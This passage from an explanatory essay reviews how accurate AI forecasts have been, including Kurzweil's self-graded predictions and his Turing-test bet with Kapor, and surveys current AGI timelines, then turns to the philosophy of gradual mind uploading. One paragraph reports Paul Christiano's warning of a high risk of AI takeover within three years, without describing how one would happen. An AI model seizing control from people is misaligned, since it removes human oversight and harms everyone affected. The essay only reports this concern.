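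A looser version, that forecasters usually expect to live to see AI, could still be true. A forty-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years expects to be alive then, even if thoughts of death played no part in the forecast. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, and he is counting on medicine to keep him alive until then. In 2009 he said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, but *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that this has not worked out.

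### Did experts do better?

The study's most quoted conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains the mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The spreadsheet recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or a layman's appeal to experts, rather than whether the forecaster was an expert. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date was therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and two others appeared in both groups.

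Armstrong then regrouped the data by occupation. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54 percent of predictions put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. Half the predictions in the last group put it more than 75 years away. The groups are small, but the predicted dates clearly differ by occupation.

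Neither version of the analysis could show who was more accurate. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so the only forecasts anyone could score were the 15 that had already failed. These necessarily had short horizons, because forecasts with longer ones could not have failed yet.

Armstrong and Sotala had a better reason to distrust experts' forecasts of AI. Researchers who study judgement have found that people become reliable at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on. A weather forecaster learns every morning whether yesterday's forecast was right, while someone predicting the first human-level AI gets at most one result in a lifetime.

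Published forecasts also make the field look more optimistic than it was. AI Impacts points out that optimists are more likely to go into AI research and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Donald Michie's 1970s survey of computer scientists gives a better picture because it covered about ten times as many people as the well-known public predictions made before 1980. It suggests that most respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014, which was correct, but their forecasts are rarely quoted.

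### Kurzweil's marks for himself

Kurzweil is unusual in having published hundreds of dated predictions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He added the first two groups to get 127 out of 147, or 86 percent, a figure his admirers still repeat.

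"Essentially correct" meant he expected the prediction to come true within another year or two. He justified the extra time by saying that the book's predictions referred to decades, not single years. He also thought it unfair to mark him down for being slightly late when his critics had said the predictions would take many decades to come true or never would.

Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 petaflops, or 2 × 10^16 operations per second, by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest computer ran at about one-eighth of that speed, and IBM was building a 20-petaflop machine, Sequoia, that it planned to start up in 2012. The prediction was therefore false, and was either about three years too early or too high by a factor of about eight. For someone trying to time an invention, though, a three-year error in a forecast made more than ten years earlier is good.

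The verdict on another prediction depends on the word "dominated". Kurzweil had written that by 2009 "warfare is dominated by unmanned intelligent airborne devices", and he counted this as right because drones were used in Afghanistan and Pakistan. *Machines of Loving Grace* also calls the prediction accurate, but describes it as saying that drones would be commonplace. Drones were commonplace in 2009, but they did not dominate that year's wars, in which soldiers and piloted aircraft still did most of the fighting.

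He was sometimes very generous to himself about what counts as a computer. He had predicted that most portable computers would not have keyboards, and marked this correct by including music players and cameras. For his prediction that people would typically have a dozen computers on and around their bodies, he counted the printer on the desk and suggested counting each processor core separately.

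Other futurists who grade their own forecasts get similar results. *More on technological forecasting accuracy* reviewed a set of forecasts made in the 1990s for 2025 and found 66 percent correct and another 22 percent essentially correct, for a total of 88 percent, slightly better than Kurzweil's result.

### What outside judges found

In late 2012 Armstrong asked volunteers to score the same book's predictions for 2009, which he divided into 172 statements. Nine people rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, and one of them rated every statement. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports their results and those of a second group recruited through a volunteering site. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and *Halfway to the Singularity* summarises the outcome. The table gives the volunteers' results as shares of all their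 individual ratings.

| Judges | Target year | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, with 12% partly correct |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | About two-thirds |

The volunteers had no special knowledge of the technologies and may have missed some that were already on sale. That could explain part of the gap between their ratings and Kurzweil's, but hardly all of it. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster and a very poor judge of his own forecasts. This seems right, since most of the predictions were specific enough that random guessing would have got far fewer than 42 percent correct.

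The percentages also depend on how a judge divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil once counted 108 predictions for 2009 in the book and later 147, while Armstrong counted 172. A volunteer gave the example of two adjoining statements, that intelligent roads were in use for long-distance travel and that local roads were still mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first false and the second true, for a score of 50 percent. But the false prediction was the interesting one, since anyone could have predicted that local roads would stay mostly conventional.

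The judges of the 2019 predictions were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false. Most of these concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images or a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. The statement they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. The second most accurate was a much less obvious prediction that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

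Allowing a little extra time would again change some verdicts. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely. Both predictions were false that year but true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic. Under his own rule, they would count as essentially correct, even though the technology had been good enough for years and people had preferred to meet in person.

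*Halfway to the Singularity* reports that many of Kurzweil's failed 1999 forecasts for 2009 had come true by 2020. Ten-year forecasts that came true after about twenty years fit two explanations equally well: Kurzweil is always about ten years early, or change takes twice as long as he expects. In the first case, his forecasts for 2029 should come true around 2039. In the second, they should take sixty years instead of thirty and come true around 2059.

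### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil's most important forecast, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, will be judged by outsiders as part of a bet. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet against it in 2002. The $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins or to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does, according to *Bet 1* (2002), the wager's public page.

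Alan Turing had left most of the details of his test open, so the two men had to write their own. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules:

- Kurzweil and Kapor each choose one member of a committee, and those two agree on a third. The committee chooses three human judges and three human contestants whom the judges don't know.
- Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text message for two hours each. That makes 24 hours of interviews in a trial, and a full test has at least three trials.
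- All four contestants may invent a life story.
- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four contestants from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

To pass the ranking reliably, a machine would have to seem more human than the people it was competing with. If it imitated people so well that the judges ranked all four contestants at random, its median rank would be high enough in only 9 trials out of 16, or 56 percent. The general rules don't specify how many of the trials it has to pass. If the committee required two out of three, such a machine would get through the ranking about 59 percent of the time, and if it required all three, about 18 percent.

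One machine has passed a much shorter Turing test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. They tested four systems over 1,023 games, from ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants took it for the human 73 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56 percent, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. The journal version of the paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports that three systems reached at least 50 percent.

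GPT-4.5 scored only 36 percent without the persona. Its abilities were the same either way, so the test measures acting at least as much as intelligence.

In 1950 Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling the machine from a person after five minutes. His date was about 25 years too early. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast was separate from his test, though people often quote it as the test's pass mark. It also describes a game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a person or a chatbot, and recognised the chatbots only 60 percent of the time.

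None of this settles the bet with Kapor. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objects that fooling many people for a few minutes is very different from fooling a trained judge for hours. The bet's rules give a judge two hours with each contestant, long enough to return to an earlier answer, teach the contestant an invented game or ask why a joke is funny. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that Kurzweil rejected 2014 newspaper reports that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, although the claim would have helped his side.

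Results also vary with the form of the conversation. A language model passed a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026, according to *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), though only 36 people completed the experiment. Machines were still easier to identify in speech, where human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) classified 73 percent of dialogues correctly. The speech result does not affect Kurzweil's bet, which allows only text.

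The wager's page listed no winner in April 2026, and the bet appears still to be open in December. Forecasters have favoured Kurzweil by varying amounts. In September 2025, Metaculus' question about the bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), put his chance of winning at 85 percent. Two months later a play-money market put it at 52 percent, according to *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. The gap may have less to do with AI than with uncertainty about the committee, which has to find judges, pay for the sessions and settle the missing details.

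Kurzweil has allowed for the possibility that he will lose his bet with Kapor. In a film he made about the singularity, an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would then win the money, but argues that his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct". This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks machines will never pass, but it would not satisfy someone who had made plans for 2029.

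### From gadgets to human-level AI

A good record of predicting gadgets is only weak evidence that a forecast of human-level AI is right. Many of Kurzweil's correct predictions followed from the fact that chips would keep getting cheaper. Someone who is right about that will also be right about lighter laptops, music players without moving parts and films sent over the internet, so fifty such successes are closer to one successful forecast than to fifty independent ones.

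His accuracy also fell as he looked further ahead. Of the volunteers' ratings, 42 percent were true or mostly true for his ten-year predictions, but only 24 percent were for his twenty-year ones, and he chose 2029 thirty years in advance. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that he tended to expect too much of hardware and biology, but that his predictions about software were generally much better. His best-known AI forecast before 2029 was that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did so a year before that. But chess programs improved fairly steadily as computers got faster, and nobody knew whether general intelligence would improve in the same way.

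In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished grind from insight. People can predict roughly how long a large amount of known work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. Their example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they guessed from its age that a proof was probably not close. A proof appeared in November 2026, which djbinder credits to Levent Alpöge working with internal Claude models. Such models had become capable largely through grind, meaning more computing and training, so grind and insight may be less separate than they seemed then. That supports Kurzweil, who always treated AI as something that would arrive on a schedule.

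Recent forecasters have still tended to predict AI's effects on work too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions, five of which had come due by September 2026. The only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The incorrect ones included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The ledger selects the most prominent claims, which are likely to be the boldest. On technical measures, forecasters have sometimes predicted too little progress. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026, for example, already looked too low by March.

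### Whether 2029 now looks early or late

By 2026, the best evidence for judging Kurzweil's 2029 date is what AI can already do, and how well the date holds up depends on the definition of strong AI. The date was too late for a short Turing test with ordinary judges, since GPT-4.5 passed one in 2025, but it looks about right for the test in his bet with Kapor. A machine could fail that test by answering too quickly or knowing too much, so a win for Kapor would not prove that AI had fallen short of human ability.

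If AGI means AI that can do most paid work at least as well as people, 2029 also looks reasonable for work done on a computer, though it could arrive earlier or later. AI already does much of the programming at some leading companies, but it has done much better on tidy tests than on messy real projects. If the definition includes nursing, plumbing and other physical work, 2029 looks early, because that work also requires capable and affordable robots.

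Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks early by his own standard, which requires AI to match the best human experts in every field, but far less early than it did when he chose it. Vinge's outer limit of 2030 also looks early unless AI research speeds up much more, because Good's ultraintelligent machine would have to surpass those experts. If strong AI means a machine that really has a mind, as Searle meant, no Turing test can show whether a predicted date was right.

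## When forecasters now expect strong AI

As of late 2026, some well-known forecasters think AI could overtake the best human experts within about a year, while the typical expert on a large panel does not expect this until after 2050. Part of this gap is real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The rest comes from different forecasting methods and definitions of strong AI.

### Asking AI researchers

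The most quoted date comes from a survey conducted in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, 15 percent of those contacted. AI agents could do little useful programming then, so the answers now mainly show what the field thought three years ago.

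The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption and ignore any advantage of simply being human, as in jury service. They were asked when such machines would be feasible, not when people would use them. The combined forecast of the 1,714 people who answered was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50 percent date was 2060.

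Half of the respondents named the years when the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 percent after 17 years for those who named years and after 34 years for those who gave chances. Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally in the published date.

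Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the curve-fitting and the averaging require judgement. Suppose three researchers are each certain of the year strong AI will arrive, but one says 2030, another 2040 and the third 2100. If we average their probabilities, the chance passes 50 percent in 2040, but if we average their years, we get 2057.

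### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Grace and colleagues also asked 774 respondents about jobs. An occupation counted as fully automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and "full automation of labor" meant that every occupation was fully automatable. Respondents again had to consider feasibility, not adoption. They gave full automation of labor a 50 percent chance by 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks.

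These dates are in the wrong order. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. The date for jobs should therefore be the same or earlier. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years, so the result is not limited to one sample.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume no major disruption to science.
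- People answering about jobs first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking about difficult cases may have pushed their dates back.
- Some may have thought of jobs, but not tasks, as including physical work.
- Some may have answered when people would actually hand jobs over to machines, despite the instructions.

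The physical-work explanation looks weak because most of the occupations people named as likely to be last were not manual. The largest group was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. The second and fourth explanations seem more likely, though nobody has tested them separately.

*AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the results, asks whether respondents really expect machines to do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two generations while the world stays much as it is. Probably few do. Most people have no settled opinion about the year 2116, so their answers depend heavily on what the question brings to mind. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the view of AI researchers should also mention 2116.

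### A newer panel of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts every month from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. It also includes superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

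LEAP's definition of AGI is unusually precise. A system on sale to the public must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost at most five times as much as a human.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters expected it in 2047.

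The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which experts give about an 80 percent chance. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, rather than 50 percent. It reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s and about 60 percent by 2065. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

Superforecasters were once far more sceptical. In a 2022 tournament, they gave AGI a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 20.5 percent chance by 2050 (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The tournament used a different definition of AGI, but that is unlikely to explain all of the increase to about 40 percent by 2047.

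Another of the panel's answers suggests that the experts are still too cautious. They expected AI to succeed at 80 percent of eight-hour software tasks by 2030. The best model could manage 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened, so reaching eight hours by 2030 would take 2.4 doublings, or one every 18 to 23 months. The task length METR measures has recently doubled every four or five months. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. The median expert had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

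Wording can affect panels too. In an earlier round, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked which would be closest to what happened. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, so anyone who expected much less had no suitable option. The objection doesn't affect the 2050 date, which came from a separate question.

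### Forecasting platforms and markets

On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, volunteers enter probabilities and can change them whenever there is news. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts of AGI, even on questions that include a robotics test, moved from about fifty years away to five years away as of 2025, or roughly 2030. They also report that the central estimates of prediction markets fall in the 2030s.

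Forecasts on prediction platforms change much faster than surveys, but their questions need rules for deciding when AGI has arrived. A machine might pass every test and still be unable to do most jobs, or it might do most jobs but fail one odd test. Forecasters on these platforms also choose to take part and tend to read the same news, so a forecast from a thousand of them may be little better than one from a hundred.

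In real-money markets, prices for distant dates can also stay wrong. A trader who thinks 2045 is too early may have to lock up money for almost twenty years to profit from being right, and few people will do that for a small gain.

### Models of computing power

Other forecasters estimate how much computing it would take to train strong AI and then work out when a company could afford it. If that is R times the computing in today's largest training run, and the largest run grows by a factor of g every year, the wait is

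T = ln R / ln g years

If R is 1,000 and g is 4, the answer is five years. If R is a million, it is ten.

Sarma and colleagues put the central estimates of such models in the 2030s. Hardware trends are fairly regular, so forecasters can estimate g reasonably well. R is harder to estimate because nobody has built strong AI and measured how much computing it took. Kurzweil tried to get around this by estimating the brain's computing power, but a brain's running speed doesn't tell us how much computing it takes to train an equally capable machine. Better algorithms also keep reducing R, at a rate that forecasters have to guess.

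### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and several others published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Writing a scenario forces forecasters to explain how one event leads to the next, but it also makes a single path look more certain than it is. Kokotajlo and his coauthors used the date they thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast because progress could be delayed by many years but could hardly come many years sooner.

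They have since revised their forecasts repeatedly. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave new dates for an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had found that METR's time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought and that coding agents had become much more useful in practice.

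A larger revision followed in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down. At that point, a company would rather have AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland now expects AI to replace researchers at least two and a half years before the date he gave in April for replacing programmers, even though programmers should be easier to replace.

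The main reason was METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. They tried several ways of turning the new estimate into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
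|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | 2027 |
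| Keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement among these six results is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. Most of them use data from Anthropic or METR's very uncertain estimate of Anthropic's progress. The last method also relies on a model that gave less than a 4 percent chance to what happened. The model may be wrong, and keeping only the few simulations that matched what happened won't fix it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

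Their original scenario has nevertheless held up well. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*. At that pace, the scenario's events for the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year.

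### What people who build AI say

Some leaders of the top AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, according to Sarma and colleagues. In July 2026, 1,386 people at these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The OpenAI co-founder John Schulman added that the leading laboratories will soon be able to build AI that outperforms the most capable humans on nearly any measure of intelligence.

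Company leaders have a reason to sound optimistic, because investors pay for growth. That explains the July statement less well, since its signatories were asking for ways to slow their own industry. They also see unreleased models before anyone else. Kokotajlo and colleagues give such views a little weight because, if nobody inside the companies expected automated programming by 2029, that would be good evidence against it.

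But insiders disagree among themselves. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) largely agreed that AI would first help with programming, then handle parts of research projects, and finally run whole projects by itself. They differed widely on when this would happen and how fast.

Company leaders' forecasts have been more accurate than their reputation suggests. AI Forecast Ledger marks as a miss the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. Todd finds that company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, with events they expected within six months typically taking six to 18 months. If their AGI forecasts are off by the same factor of one to three, the AGI they expect in one to four years would arrive in one to twelve.

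Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, and his 2018 essay argued for a slow takeoff. In November 2026 he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as *Forbes Australia* reported. AI would have to be extremely capable to take control from people who resisted, so he must think there is a serious chance of such systems by the end of 2029. This doesn't imply that his median date for strong AI is that early, since many people would call a 20 percent chance of a takeover high. He can also still expect a slow takeoff, since even that would be very fast by ordinary standards.

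### Milestones already passed

Forecasters' worst recent mistakes were about mathematics. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top journals, and 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. There are seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to Todd, researchers in a follow-up survey in December 2024 expected AI to solve a long-standing problem of this kind in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median LEAP expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040.

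In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Both results came less than two years after the December survey. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Riemann proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step.

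AI has also reached some easier milestones early. In 2023, researchers gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and coding agents can already do that kind of work. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. AI had reached 94 percent by September 2026. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better.

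AI's success in mathematics is a reason to distrust the old dates, but it doesn't provide a new one. Moving the 2047 date about 24 years earlier, to match the error about the Millennium problems, would be a mistake because the researchers got the order wrong as well as the speed. They expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem three years after it could do every task better than people. These dates conflict, since solving such a problem is itself a task, but they suggest that the researchers saw great mathematics as one of the last abilities AI would acquire. AI acquired it early, while jobs such as wiring a new house, which respondents put 17 years away, still need an electrician.

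### How a definition moves the date

METR's measurements can show how much a date depends on the definition. Suppose "automated programmer" means AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time at software tasks of a given length. The best model could do this for tasks of about 3.1 hours in May 2026. If the length doubles every four months, the number of months until it reaches L hours is

4 × log₂(L / 3.1)

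With 2,000 working hours in a year, different choices of L give these dates:

| Task length required | Date reached |
|---|---|
| One working day | October 2026 |
| One working month | April 2028 |
| One working year | June 2029 |
| Three working years | End of 2029 |

Every row uses the same measurement and trend, but the dates span more than three years. Kokotajlo made one of these changes in April, when he lowered his requirement from three years to one. A new model had impressed him, but he could have made the change without any new data. It makes the date about six months earlier at his doubling time, and would make it 19 months earlier if the length doubled only once a year.

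Some forecasts of AGI do not define the term. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that the latest *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Benaich grades his predictions every year, but it is hard to see how he will grade this one.

Definitions can't explain every disagreement, though. Forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will improve. Lifland and colleagues forecast AI that beats the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while LEAP's definition requires only that AI beat most professionals at 90 percent of them. LEAP's version should be easier to achieve, even with its limit on cost. Yet LEAP's experts expect it in about 2050 or later, while Lifland and colleagues think the harder version may well arrive before 2028.

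### Why some still expect decades

The argument that strong AI is still a long way off starts with the difference between doing a task adequately and doing a job well. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's answers to text-based work tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in mid-2024 to more than 70 percent in late 2025. If this steady, broad improvement continues, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030.

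However, success in this study meant work of "minimally sufficient quality", whereas LEAP's definition requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional. Small gains in reliability also matter a great deal in long projects. If AI gets each step of a 20-step project right 95 percent of the time, it will complete the project without a mistake only 36 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent if it gets each step right 99 percent of the time. AI can check and correct its own work, but some mistakes are hard to notice until much later. The date when AI can do every job also depends on the occupation it takes longest to master.

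Money could also run short. If the most expensive training run costs $10 billion and the cost triples every year, a single run would cost about $65 trillion after eight years, more than half of what the world produces in a year. Spending would have to slow long before that. If AI still has serious weaknesses by then, further progress will depend on cheaper chips and better ideas, which may come much more slowly. Advocates of an intelligence explosion reply that AI itself will supply the ideas.

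AI has also not yet had a large effect on economic growth or employment. Todd agrees, though he thinks most people underestimated AI. If a definition of strong AI includes physical work, AI will take longer to meet it.

These are good reasons to expect a long wait before machines can do every job, but weaker reasons to expect one for work done on a computer, where progress has repeatedly beaten experts' forecasts. The argument about money also suggests that the yearly chance of strong AI arriving will probably vary over the coming decades. It may be high for the next several years, while spending is still growing quickly, and then fall. It is therefore reasonable to think that strong AI is quite likely by the early 2030s, but that it could take until 2050 or later if it hasn't arrived by then.

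## Whether a person is better uploaded gradually or all at once

An upload might not be conscious, and even if it is, it might not be the same person as the original. Many people think the second risk depends on the method. They would let surgeons replace their brain a little at a time over several years, but they would refuse a machine that scanned and destroyed the brain before building a new one, because the result would be "just a copy".

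Chalmers has given the best-known arguments that a person would survive being uploaded gradually. Some critics deny that a person would survive even gradual uploading. Others argue that if a person would survive it, they would also survive being scanned and uploaded all at once.

### Four ways to upload a person

Hans Moravec imagined the most famous gradual procedure in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes the operation:

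1. The patient lies awake with an open skull. A robot surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain.
2. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and record the pulses passing between neurons. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer and runs it on a computer beside the bed.
3. The surgeon compares the program's signals with those of the real tissue and adjusts the program until they almost match.
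4. The patient presses a button, and electrodes replace the tissue's output with the program's. The patient can press and release it many times, and should feel no difference.
5. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer of tissue, which no longer affects anything, and starts on the next.

Eventually the skull is empty and the program does all the thinking. The surgeon withdraws the hand, the old body dies, and the computer is ready for a new one. Moravec meant this as more than a thought experiment. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he called such procedures "real, highly desirable, possibilities for the foreseeable future".

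In the nanoscale version of gradual replacement, tiny devices rather than a surgeon replace the neurons. Chalmers suggests that each device might leave its neuron's inputs and outputs in place and send the processing to an outside computer by radio.

In destructive scan-and-copy, technicians would first preserve the brain by cooling it to a glassy solid or filling it with plastic, and might not run the model until years later. Non-destructive copying would leave the original person alive. Without a good enough scanner, it would need nanoscale devices that learned to imitate the neurons but didn't replace them.

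Only destructive scan-and-copy has any basis in current technology. Researchers can already preserve, slice and map a fly's brain, though they can't yet turn the map into a faithful emulation. Existing brain implants record from neurons or stimulate them, but none can take over everything that even one neuron does. Philosophers therefore usually assume that each procedure works perfectly, and ask whether the person would survive even then.

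### One percent a month

Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1 percent of a man's brain every month with silicon circuits that do exactly the same job. After 100 months, no biological brain remains. If the man's name is Dave, the argument for his survival goes as follows:

1. After each month's operation, the person in Dave's body is the same person as before it.
2. If this is true of every month, the person there after 100 months is the person who was there at the start.
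3. So the person there after 100 months is Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, since if a is b and b is c, then a is c. The first premise is also hard to reject. Someone who thinks losing 1 percent of a brain might end a person can imagine smaller steps, down to a single neuron. If replacing one neuron can kill someone, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing us without our noticing.

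The obvious objection is that the same kind of reasoning can lead to false conclusions. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, so by repeating the step we can "prove" that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap. Perhaps survival, like being a heap, comes in degrees. If 99 percent of Dave survived each operation, only about 37 percent of him would be left after 100 of them, even though no single operation did much harm.

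Chalmers accepts that someone could take this position, but he sees no reason to think Dave is dying slowly rather than living throughout. Our bodies also replace the matter in our brains over the years, and few people regard that as a slow death. Although the objection shows that the argument falls short of a proof, a critic still has to explain what Dave has lost, because we don't already know that the silicon brain isn't his in the way we know that one grain isn't a heap.

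One candidate is similarity to his earlier self. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid imagined an old general who remembers being a young officer, who in turn remembered being a boy. The general has forgotten being the boy. If being the same person meant remembering the earlier one, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy. The second premise would then be false. Most of us would still say that the boy lived to be a general, so survival seems to need only a chain of overlapping links. Gradual replacement provides such a chain, and at the end Dave would even remember his childhood as well as he ever did.

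Chalmers also gives an argument that doesn't depend on counting steps. If Dave stays awake, replacing a few neurons won't interrupt his consciousness from one moment to the next. His consciousness will then continue as a single stream throughout the process, and Chalmers thinks a person whose stream of consciousness continues has survived. This is probably the best reason to prefer the gradual method, but it assumes that the silicon circuits keep Dave conscious.

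### Would experience fade?

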